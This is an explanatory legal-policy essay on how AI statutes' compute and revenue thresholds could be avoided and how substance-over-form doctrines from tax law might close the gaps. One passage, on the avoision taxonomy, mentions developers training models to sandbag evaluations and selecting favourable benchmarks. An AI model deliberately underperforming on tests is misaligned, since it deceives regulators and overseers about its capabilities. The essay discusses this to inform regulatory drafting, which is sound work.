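# Anti-Evasion Clauses and Substance-over-Form Tests for AI Regulation

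## Thresholds in AI law and the idea of looking past legal form

An anti-evasion clause targets people who arrange their affairs so that a law does not apply to them. Many such clauses rest on a principle lawyers call substance over form, under which the legal consequences of an arrangement depend on what it does rather than what its documents call it. Courts and legislatures developed both the clauses and the principle mainly in tax and finance, where large sums depend on how a transaction is classified.

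California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted statutes for the most advanced AI models. All four place their heaviest duties on developers above a measurable threshold, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the developer's yearly revenue. A developer slightly below the threshold has far fewer duties, and sometimes none. This gives companies a reason to stay below it, so people who draft AI statutes should find it useful to study how tax and finance lawyers have handled the same incentive.

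### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

An AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts by running data through the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. It equals the number of operations each chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of chips and the number of seconds they run. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Thirty thousand of them would need a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations, the figure in the American statutes.

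Legislators care about what a model can do, and training compute is a rough guide to that. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its errors in predicting text it has not seen. Errors fall along a fairly smooth curve as compute grows, provided data and parameters grow to match. Ability at real tasks also rises with compute, though less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute therefore indicates a model's general capability fairly well but is a poor guide to which particular tasks it can do.

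The practical advantages of a compute threshold probably matter as much. A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of data, both of which the developer chooses. If the threshold were based on test scores, developers wouldn't know whether the law covered a model until they had trained it. An outsider can also check the compute figure afterwards. And because training a frontier model costs many millions of dollars, a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a written exemption.

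The weakness is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another paper from the same institute, warns that definitions with nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. There is also no agreed way to count compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. A statute therefore has to specify what goes into the total.

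### The lines now in force or enacted

The figure of 10^26 operations entered American policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It used the figure again in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

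SB 53 sets two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

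Most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to developers above both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, pointed out soon after enactment. A developer can avoid most of the statute by staying under either one. At the time, outside analysts estimated that "only a few" models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI, and expected the other major laboratories to follow soon.

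New York adopted the same thresholds as California only after amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the original covered a company if it had spent more than $100 million on compute in total and more than $5 million on at least one frontier model. It also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, that is, trained on the stronger model's outputs. The amendment removed both provisions. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches California's almost word for word, including the 10^26 operations, the $500 million and the affiliate clause. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to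 the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers have until the effective date to register.

Illinois followed with a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and that also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from that date, while the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor each year start on January 1, 2028. The act uses the same thresholds as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes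 a common template across the three states. This makes compliance easier, but it also means that a structure that falls below California's thresholds will usually fall below the other two states' as well.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, reserves its strictest tier for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The European count is broader than the American one and includes compute for generating synthetic training data, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. As adopted, the Act applies the duties for this tier from August 2025 and lets the Commission fine model providers from August 2026.

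The two systems also differ in who can change the threshold. The Commission can amend the European threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to implementing SB 53, describes which companies the law should cover as one of the choices still open.

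### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Suppose a town lets drivers park free for two hours on its main street, so that spaces open up for other shoppers, and charges anyone who stays longer. A driver who leaves after an hour and fifty minutes has avoided the charge. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs within the letter of a rule so that it does not apply, and nobody minds it here. A driver who alters the arrival time on his ticket has evaded the charge, which means he has escaped the rule by illegal means. A shop owner who drives around the block every two hours and returns to the same space follows the wording of the rule but still occupies the space all day, which the rule was meant to prevent. Conduct like hers, on the border between avoidance and evasion, is called avoision.

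The AI versions are easy to supply. A developer whose product needs only 9 × 10^25 operations, and who stops there, is like the early leaver. One that uses 2 × 10^26 and reports half of it is lying, and ordinary penalties for false statements deal with liars. The shop owner's counterpart is a developer that divides one training project between two companies on paper. Here the wording of the statute favours the developer and its purpose does not, and a court has to decide which prevails. (Some finance statutes stretch the word "evasion" to cover lawful-looking structures of this sort, so a drafter who uses the word should define it.)

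The best-known American answer came from a tax case, *Gregory v. Helvering*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1935. Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the tax code at the time let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a corporate reorganisation, which it defined to include a transfer of assets from one corporation to another under the same owner's control.

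So in September 1928 she set up a new company, Averill. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued its own stock to her. Three days after that she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares in the liquidation, sold them, and reported a capital gain, which was taxed less. Averill never did any other business, but each step matched the words of the statute.

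The Supreme Court taxed her as if United Mortgage had paid a dividend. Lawyers call this recharacterisation, which means applying the law to an arrangement as if it had taken the form that matches its substance. Justice Sutherland affirmed that a taxpayer may reduce her taxes by any means the law permits, but asked whether the transaction, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended". Apart from saving tax, Gregory's six-day company did nothing to reorganise a business. She lost more because the transaction lacked substance than because of her motive, and much of the later law on tax avoidance is an attempt to state that reasoning in usable terms.

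### Rules and standards

The tax code's definition of a reorganisation was a rule, and the Court added a looser test, which legal theorists call a standard. Rules and standards differ in when their content is decided. A legislature settles a rule beforehand ("more than 10^26 operations"), so applying it later takes little more than measurement. With a standard ("an unreasonable risk"), a court or agency works out what the words require after someone has acted.

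Biden's executive order defined the same category of model both by capability and by compute. Its general definition covered models with high performance at tasks that "pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. Its interim definition, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote a better one, essentially set two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations for most models and a lower figure for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. A laboratory could calculate before training whether a model would meet the compute threshold. To apply the general definition, it had to build the model, test it, and guess how an official would interpret "serious". But a laboratory near the compute threshold could avoid it by cutting one per cent from a training run, which would not take a model with dangerous abilities outside the general definition.

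In an influential 1992 article, the law professor Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules are preferable where the same situation comes up often. By that reasoning, standards seem to suit frontier AI, because only a handful of companies train such models. But thousands of other firms and universities need to know that a law does *not* apply to them, and a numerical threshold lets them confirm this with almost no effort. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that vague coverage leads some companies to overcomply out of caution and others to undercomply by mistake, and produces lawsuits over scope.

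California has relied heavily on rules. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, the statute requires it to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider consistency with federal and international thresholds and input from stakeholders. None of these five factors concerns how easily a developer could arrange its affairs to avoid being covered. Outside verification can help catch a developer that misreports its compute, but not one that reports accurate figures for an artificial structure.

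A drafter can keep a numerical threshold and still address developers who arrange their work to avoid it, by adding a standard that applies only to such arrangements. The standard would not affect most firms, but developers close to the threshold would lose some of the certainty that the number gave them.

### What a test of purpose cannot reach

Two developers might each build a model as capable as those the law regulates, yet stay under its compute threshold. The first has a project that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations and splits it on paper between two companies so that neither crosses the threshold. The second finds a better training method and needs only 6 × 10^25. Justice Sutherland's question is what each developer's choice accomplished apart from escaping the statute. If the split accomplished nothing else, a court can add the two companies' operations together. The better training method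 saved money and time, and the second developer would have used it even if the statute had never existed. A court would also have nothing to recharacterise, because the model really did take 6 × 10^25 operations.

Models of the second kind already exist. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below California's compute threshold, although US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with limited access to advanced chips has a strong reason to use less compute, regardless of California's law.

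Efficiency gains will keep adding to the number of capable models that fall below compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower figure, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. A level of performance that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 came into force would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later on the faster estimate, and about 2 × 10^25 on the slower one. Both are well under the American threshold, so a model could fall below it without its developer trying to evade the law.

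California's SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. An anti-evasion clause is the wrong tool for regulating a developer that stays below a compute threshold because its training is efficient, since the regulator would have to prove a purpose of evasion that the developer never had. To cover that developer, a legislature has to change the threshold or measure something other than compute.

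## List the ways around a threshold and decide which to catch

A developer can stay below a threshold by changing how it builds a model, which company builds it, or where. Engineers and deal lawyers were using most of these techniques before any AI statute existed, usually for other reasons, so banning them all would also ban a good deal of ordinary work.

### Technical routes

The simplest technical way around a compute threshold is to stop a training run early. A developer that planned 1.05 × 10^26 operations and stops at 9.9 × 10^25 uses about 6 per cent less compute and falls outside the American statutes. It would hardly notice the difference in the model's performance. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, calculated from published scaling data that a model needs about 14.4 per cent more compute to reduce its prediction error by 2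 per cent, which they treat as the smallest detectable improvement.

Dividing the training takes more planning. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, stop, and later spend another 8 × 10^25 on "fine-tuning" it with general-purpose data. Each stage is below the threshold, but the total is well above it. Biden's executive order didn't make clear whether the later stage counted, and California's vetoed SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act largely prevent this by adding the stages together. A sale between the stages is harder to deal with. SB 53 is most naturally read as requiring a buyer who continues the training to count the seller's operations too, but a buyer could dispute that reading.

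Developers can also build several small models and combine them. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers linked six openly available language models so that each could read the others' answers. The combination beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark, although every model in it had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Other researchers splice parts of different models into one. Harned found it unclear how a compute threshold would apply to these combined models, since no single training run produced them.

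Distillation saves more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a "student" model may need as little as a tenth of the compute used to train its "teacher". The variant that looks most like deliberate evasion uses what they call an "incognito" teacher. The developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never sells it, and markets only a student that falls below. California's law would still cover this developer, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer. The European position is less settled, but Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models companies never release. A developer that distils someone else's model is in a stronger position, since none of the three state laws counts the teacher's compute against it.

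Finally, a developer can shift compute from training to inference, the computing a model does to answer each request. A smaller model can reason for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. The gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where they continue much further.

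Cost limits this route, because each request becomes hundreds of times more expensive to serve. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this might keep the problem smaller than expected, but developers now routinely sell models that reason at length because the answers are better. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the European threshold, Biden's order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none of them attached a duty to inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly argues that the AI Act's phrase "cumulative" training compute would need a very generous reading to cover inference. Users can do the same thing without the developer's help by sending a model the same prompt many times and picking the best result, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes.

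### Organisational routes

A company can also leave the model as it is and change who trains it, most obviously by putting the training run in a subsidiary. SB 53's affiliate clause stops a subsidiary with no income from escaping the revenue test. The clause covers only revenue, though, so a group that divides its compute among subsidiaries may still be able to argue that none of them meets the compute threshold.

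A nominally independent firm is a harder case. Consider a start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains frontier models using a large company's money and chips, then licenses the models to that company. If the large company has no legal control, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a "large" one, and nobody has to write a framework for catastrophic risk. British merger law can reach relationships like this if one firm has "material influence" over another's commercial policy, which is the lowest level of control that can bring a deal under review, according to the law firm Weil. The test does not catch every partnership. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's merger regulator, accepted that Microsoft had no material influence over the French developer Mistral.

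Moving training abroad does little to avoid a law that applies where people use the product, as the AI Act mostly does, but it does more if the law depends on where the developer is or where the training happens. Congress expressly addressed offshore structures when it regulated swaps.

The last route is to hire a rival's staff and license its models without buying the company. The hiring company ends up with most of what the rival had, but it didn't train the models and the two companies are not affiliates.

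### The avoision taxonomy

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to predict such behaviour under the AI Act. It sorts the behaviour into three tiers by how much of the law a firm escapes.

Firms in the first tier try to get outside the Act's scope. A company might place a human reviewer between an AI system and the final decision, then argue that the system is not autonomous and so is not legally an "AI system". Yew and colleagues compare this to seed producers who, once the EU regulated genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to breed unregulated crops with similar qualities. In the second tier, firms accept that the Act applies but claim one of its exemptions, such as those for scientific research and open-source software. One example is "open-washing", where a developer releases a model under a nominally free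 licence but holds back documentation or other things people need to use it. In the third tier, firms stay within the Act but seek a category with lighter rules. A company selling AI to schools might describe its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching, to avoid the stricter rules for high-risk educational systems.

To count as avoision, conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent, and make economic sense compared with complying. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which might well change a small firm's plans. But a developer that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, which Pistillo and Villalobos price at about $100 million, would hardly restructure itself to save €400,000. It would more likely be trying to avoid delay, disclosure or exposure to lawsuits.

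None of the criteria concerns the firm's motive. A developer that stays below the threshold only because its training is efficient would meet the first and third, and arguably the second. The paper's discussion of systemic risk includes powerful small models under the heading "FLOP-gaming", next to distillation and decentralised training. Decentralised training spreads the work over many devices, which makes the total hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it. Criteria this broad are useful for finding weak points in a law, but they would be a poor basis for penalties because they group an efficient developer with one that splits a run on paper.

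The same discussion covers ways to make a model look less capable, since the AI Act can also classify a model by its test results. A developer might "benchmark shop", reporting only tests on which the model does badly. Or it might deliberately train the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Yew and colleagues liken sandbagging to the devices that Volkswagen fitted to its cars to cut emissions during tests. The comparison suggests that sandbagging belongs with evasion. A ban on misleading statements would cover a developer that rigs a test to deceive a regulator, without any anti-avoidance clause.

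Their recommendations follow the three tiers:

- For scope, lawmakers should clarify that adding a human reviewer or a layer of ordinary software does not take an AI system outside the Act.
- For exemptions, technical standards should spell out what a developer has to release in order to count as open source.
- For categories, the EU should consider requiring independent risk assessments, and standard-setters should say how to count operations in decentralised training and which benchmarks are meaningful.

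These are all repairs to particular definitions. The paper does not propose a general power to disregard abusive arrangements.

Yew and colleagues admit that they had little documented avoision under the AI Act to work from, and they rely largely on precedents from other fields. Cases have had little time to appear since. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests only on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Practitioners do report a mild form of third-tier behaviour. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough can become its legal "provider", with all the duties that brings, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that businesses typically try to avoid this. This may not be avoision at all,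 since a company that makes only small changes is arguably doing what the law intends.

### How AI companies have responded to other legal lines

Better evidence comes from export controls and merger law. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The measure multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with the data rate cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

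In October 2023 the department dropped the data rate from its test. The new rule restricted any chip that scored 4,800 or more on processing power alone. It also restricted chips that scored 1,600 or more and at least 5.92 per square millimetre of silicon. The A800 scores 4,992 and the H800 almost 16,000, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell either one to China. It responded with the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter set of controls began.

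Nvidia was open about what it was doing, and the A800 did have a slower connection, so a court asked to look past form to substance would have had little basis for finding evasion. The department chose a better measure, without having to prove anything about Nvidia's purpose. But the change took a year, during which Nvidia sold the redesigned chips. DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. California's Department of Technology could not respond even that fast, since it can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

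The merger case concerns Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two founders, but did not buy the company. Microsoft paid $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

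The CMA decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger it could review. British law asks whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise means the activities of a business, whatever legal entity carries them on. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it, so the development team is the core of the business. It added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could be enough even without a licence. In measuring the companies' share of the British chatbot market, it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI had given it material influence over that company. The CMA then cleared the deal, since Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and put little pressure on its competitors.

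Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright, because it already had its own chatbot. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent". The CMA didn't have to settle the question, because the British test depends on what changed hands, whatever the reason.

American law gives regulators less basis for reviewing hiring deals. Companies must notify the government before large mergers (those above $133.9 million in 2026), but only if the buyer acquires "assets or stock". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were using hiring deals to avoid merger review. He also raised the question of when such a deal counts as acquiring assets, Mondaq's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* reports. That month, his fellow commissioner Mark Meador warned against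 "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a hiring deal even if nobody had filed for review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In February, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a call by several senators for the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate three recent deals.

These were statements of intent. By then Amazon had hired the founders of Adept, and Nvidia had licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its chief executive. Regulators had looked at such deals but had not unwound any by mid-January, according to The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

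Nvidia's redesigns are the clearest evidence that an AI company will design a product to fit a numerical limit in a regulation. The hiring deals are weaker evidence, because the buyers may have wanted only the people. Neither shows that a developer has arranged its training to avoid a compute threshold. But AI statutes regulate some of the same companies, so a drafter should expect similar behaviour if compliance becomes expensive enough.

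### The case for leaving some routes open

Some ways around a threshold produce the result the legislature wanted. If compute is a fair guide to danger, a developer that uses half the threshold amount has built a less dangerous model, and regulators have no reason to pursue it. Yew and colleagues also accept that loopholes sometimes produce useful innovation. Distillation and better training methods make AI cheaper for everyone, and a clause that treated them as suspicious would mostly burden people who aren't trying to avoid the law.

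A broad clause would also leave many small developers unsure whether the rules apply to them. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggested ignoring fine-tuning that uses less than 15 per cent of the original training compute. Typical fine-tuning uses under 1 per cent, so almost everyone would be exempt, but a developer that retrained a model and called it fine-tuning would not.

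Regulators also have limited staff and depend heavily on what developers tell them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its enforcement powers were due to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the three jurisdictions it reviewed had an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect training spread across reporting boundaries. A clause that regulators cannot enforce mainly constrains developers who would have complied anyway.

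A threshold may cover very little, however, if the legislature leaves too many ways around it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) compared ways of regulating firms that can move close to a legal boundary. Ordinary updating of the rules lowered consumer harm only slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194 on the paper's scale, and had no reliable effect on how closely firms clustered at the boundary. A design aimed at preventing gaming cut harm by 0.025 and reduced the clustering. These results support having some anti-avoidance provision, but they don't settle which routes an AI statute should cover.

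A workable test is whether the route changed the model or only the paperwork. In the table below, a route is abuse if the same people would have built the same model anyway and the arrangement only relabels who did what, and a legitimate choice if the developer really did build something smaller or cheaper. A route is a gap in the law if it leaves a capable model unregulated, whatever the developer's motive. One example is ESM3, a model for designing proteins. Its developers trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it still belongs in the strictest tier. The Commission could put it there under its power to designate individual models.

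| Route | Classification | Clause it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run short of the threshold | Legitimate choice | None |
| Using a more efficient training method | Legitimate choice; a gap if the model is as capable as regulated ones | A capability test or a power to designate |
| Splitting one run into stages or between owners | Abuse | A rule that adds the stages together |
| Combining separately trained small models | Gap | A capability test for the combined system |
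| Distilling from one's own unreleased teacher | Abuse if the developer withholds the teacher to escape duties | Duties that begin with training, not with sale |
| Distilling from another company's model | Gap | A rule for capability-equivalent models |
| Shifting compute from training to inference | Gap | A measure that includes inference, or a capability test |
| Rigging or selecting test results | Abuse, and often evasion | A ban on misleading the regulator, with independent testing |
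| Training in an affiliate | Abuse if the split has no other purpose | Consolidation of compute as well as revenue |
| Training in a nominally independent firm | Abuse if another company directs the work | A control test that looks beyond shareholdings |
| Moving training abroad | Legitimate choice if the developer also leaves the market; otherwise abuse | Duties that follow the place of use |
| Hiring a rival's staff and licensing its models | Usually a legitimate choice; a gap if nobody keeps the rival's safety duties | A transfer rule based on activities, like the British "enterprise" |

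## Write a test of effect and purpose: the economic substance doctrine

A rule against splitting a training run only on paper needs wording that distinguishes such a split from a real one. American tax law has had similar wording for transactions since 2010, in section 7701(o) of the tax code. It codifies the reasoning that defeated Evelyn Gregory in 1935, which lawyers now call the economic substance doctrine. A transaction that fails the test earns no tax benefit, even if it meets every technical condition for one.

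### Section 7701(o), element by element

The wording comes from the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 4872*, a law mostly about health care. Judges had applied the doctrine for decades without a statute, but some were uncomfortable doing so. In *Economic Substance Doctrine*, Wells (2010) traces the codification partly to *Coltec Industries v. United States*. The trial court wrote in 2004 that using the doctrine to override compliance with the tax code would violate the separation of powers. An appeals court vacated the decision, but Congress evidently wanted the doctrine in writing. The drafter of an AI statute has more reason to write it down, since AI law has no comparable line of cases.

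Section 7701(o) covers only a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and courts must decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section. Courts disagree about what that means.

A transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, both apart from federal income tax effects. Evidence of the effect comes mostly from contracts and accounts, while evidence of purpose tends to come from emails and testimony.

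A company that borrows $100 million from a bank and lends it straight back on the same terms has changed nothing, so it fails the effect test whatever its purpose. A company that buys a risky bond only for the tax deduction could make or lose money, so it passes the effect test but fails the purpose test. Under section 7701(o) both companies fail, but some earlier courts would have let the bond buyer keep its deduction. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* quotes a 1985 decision under which a court, to rule against the taxpayer, had to find both that the taxpayer had no business purpose and that there was no reasonable possibility of profit.

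Taxpayers often defend a transaction by saying it might have made money. Expected profit counts only if its present value (its value today) is "substantial in relation to" the present value of the expected tax benefit. Suppose a company expects a profit of $10 million ten years from now and an immediate tax saving of $40 million. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the profit is worth about $6.1 million today. Fees count as expenses, so an adviser's upfront fee of $3 million reduces the profit's present value to $3.1 million, less than 8 per cent of the tax saving. Congress set no minimum percentage, but a court would have trouble calling that profit substantial.

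Before 2010, courts disagreed about how much profit was enough. The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), required a profit that was more than nominal compared with the deductions. Other courts accepted a "reasonable possibility of profit" of no stated size (Society of Actuaries, 2010). Congress wrote the comparison into the law to stop taxpayers from relying on remote chances of profit, according to the blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026). A taxpayer does not have to show a profit if the transaction had some other real effect and purpose.

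Some smaller provisions rule out arguments that taxpayers would predictably make. A saving in state income tax does not count as a separate reason for a transaction if it comes with the federal saving. An improvement in a company's accounts does not count either if it results from paying less federal tax. "Transaction" includes a series of transactions, so a taxpayer cannot insist that a court examine each document alone.

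### Joining artificial steps into one

Under the older step transaction doctrine, courts treat a series of formally separate steps as a single transaction. Say a company wants to sell a building for cash, but the sale would be taxable. Instead it puts the building into a new partnership, and the buyer puts in the cash. The next day the partnership gives the cash to the company and the building to the buyer. Each step might be tax-free by itself, but together they amount to a sale.

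Judges have used three tests to decide when to join steps:

- Under the binding commitment test, a court joins them if the parties were legally obliged to take the later steps when they took the first one. A contract to dissolve the partnership the next day would satisfy it.
- Under the interdependence test, the question is whether the early steps would have been pointless without the later ones. Nobody would put a building into a partnership for one night.
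- Under the end result test, a court looks for a plan from the outset to reach a particular outcome. Emails about selling the building would probably be enough.

The binding commitment test is the narrowest and the easiest to avoid, because the parties can leave the commitment unwritten. The end result test is the broadest and gives the least certainty. Whichever test it uses, a court can combine only steps that actually happened, as a federal appeals court explained in *Grove v. Commissioner* (1973).

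Unlike the economic substance doctrine, the step transaction doctrine does not require the government to show that the transaction as a whole was pointless. The building really changed hands for cash, and the seller pays tax on a sale. The doctrine therefore closely fits a divided training run, which also produces something real.

### Project Soy

The most important recent decision on section 7701(o) is *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in April 2026 on a tax plan codenamed Project Soy.

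American companies pay tax each year on certain earnings of the foreign companies they control. Under rules Congress wrote in 2017, an American owner owed this tax only if it still held the foreign company on the last day of that company's tax year. When an owner sold the foreign company, the gain counted as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's earnings, and the owner could deduct that dividend. The trial court found that Congress meant this deduction only for earnings exempt from the annual tax. But an owner that sold just before the year ended could avoid the annual tax on the earnings and still use those earnings to support the deduction. Liberty Global and its advisers called this a "last day of year rule/mismatch".

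To exploit it, Liberty Global, an American company with a British parent, needed a foreign company with large earnings. It controlled a Belgian telecommunications group, in which a holding company owned an operating company. American tax law treated the operating company as a branch of the holding company. Project Soy then went through four steps in late December 2018:

1. The operating company cut the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which left it owing billions of dollars to the holding company.
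2. The holding company bought a financing subsidiary from the operating company for $4. This subsidiary had lent money to the operating company, and for tax purposes its loans now belonged to the holding company.
3. The operating company replaced some of its stock with debt and debt-like shares, and converted to a different Belgian corporate form. American tax law now treated it as a separate corporation. Debts that the law had ignored, as debts between parts of one company, suddenly existed for tax purposes, and the holding company recorded a gain as if it had exchanged the business for them and for new shares.
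4. On December 28, Liberty Global's British subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion note, at a gain of $2.4 billion.

Steps 1 to 3 used transactions within the group to create about $4.8 billion in earnings. That was more than enough to turn the whole gain into a deductible dividend, so Liberty Global claimed a $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. In 2019 the Treasury had issued a retroactive regulation to close the gap. The trial court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not first invited public comment, so the government relied on the economic substance doctrine instead.

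Liberty Global admitted that steps 1 to 3 did not change its economic position in a meaningful way and served no substantial non-tax purpose, and that it would probably not have taken them without the sale in step 4. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because the plan complied with the code and used ordinary transactions, such as forming a corporation, that the doctrine does not cover.

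The majority rejected this by looking at Project Soy as a whole. A 2010 congressional report, quoted by the law firm Proskauer, lists "basic business transactions" that Congress did not mean to disturb, such as financing a company with debt instead of shares. Judge Murphy held that a plan does not become a basic business transaction just because some of its steps are. Otherwise, he reasoned, lawyers would protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps. He concluded that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". The court disallowed the entire deduction but disregarded only steps 1 to 3, so the sale in step 4 stood and became taxable.

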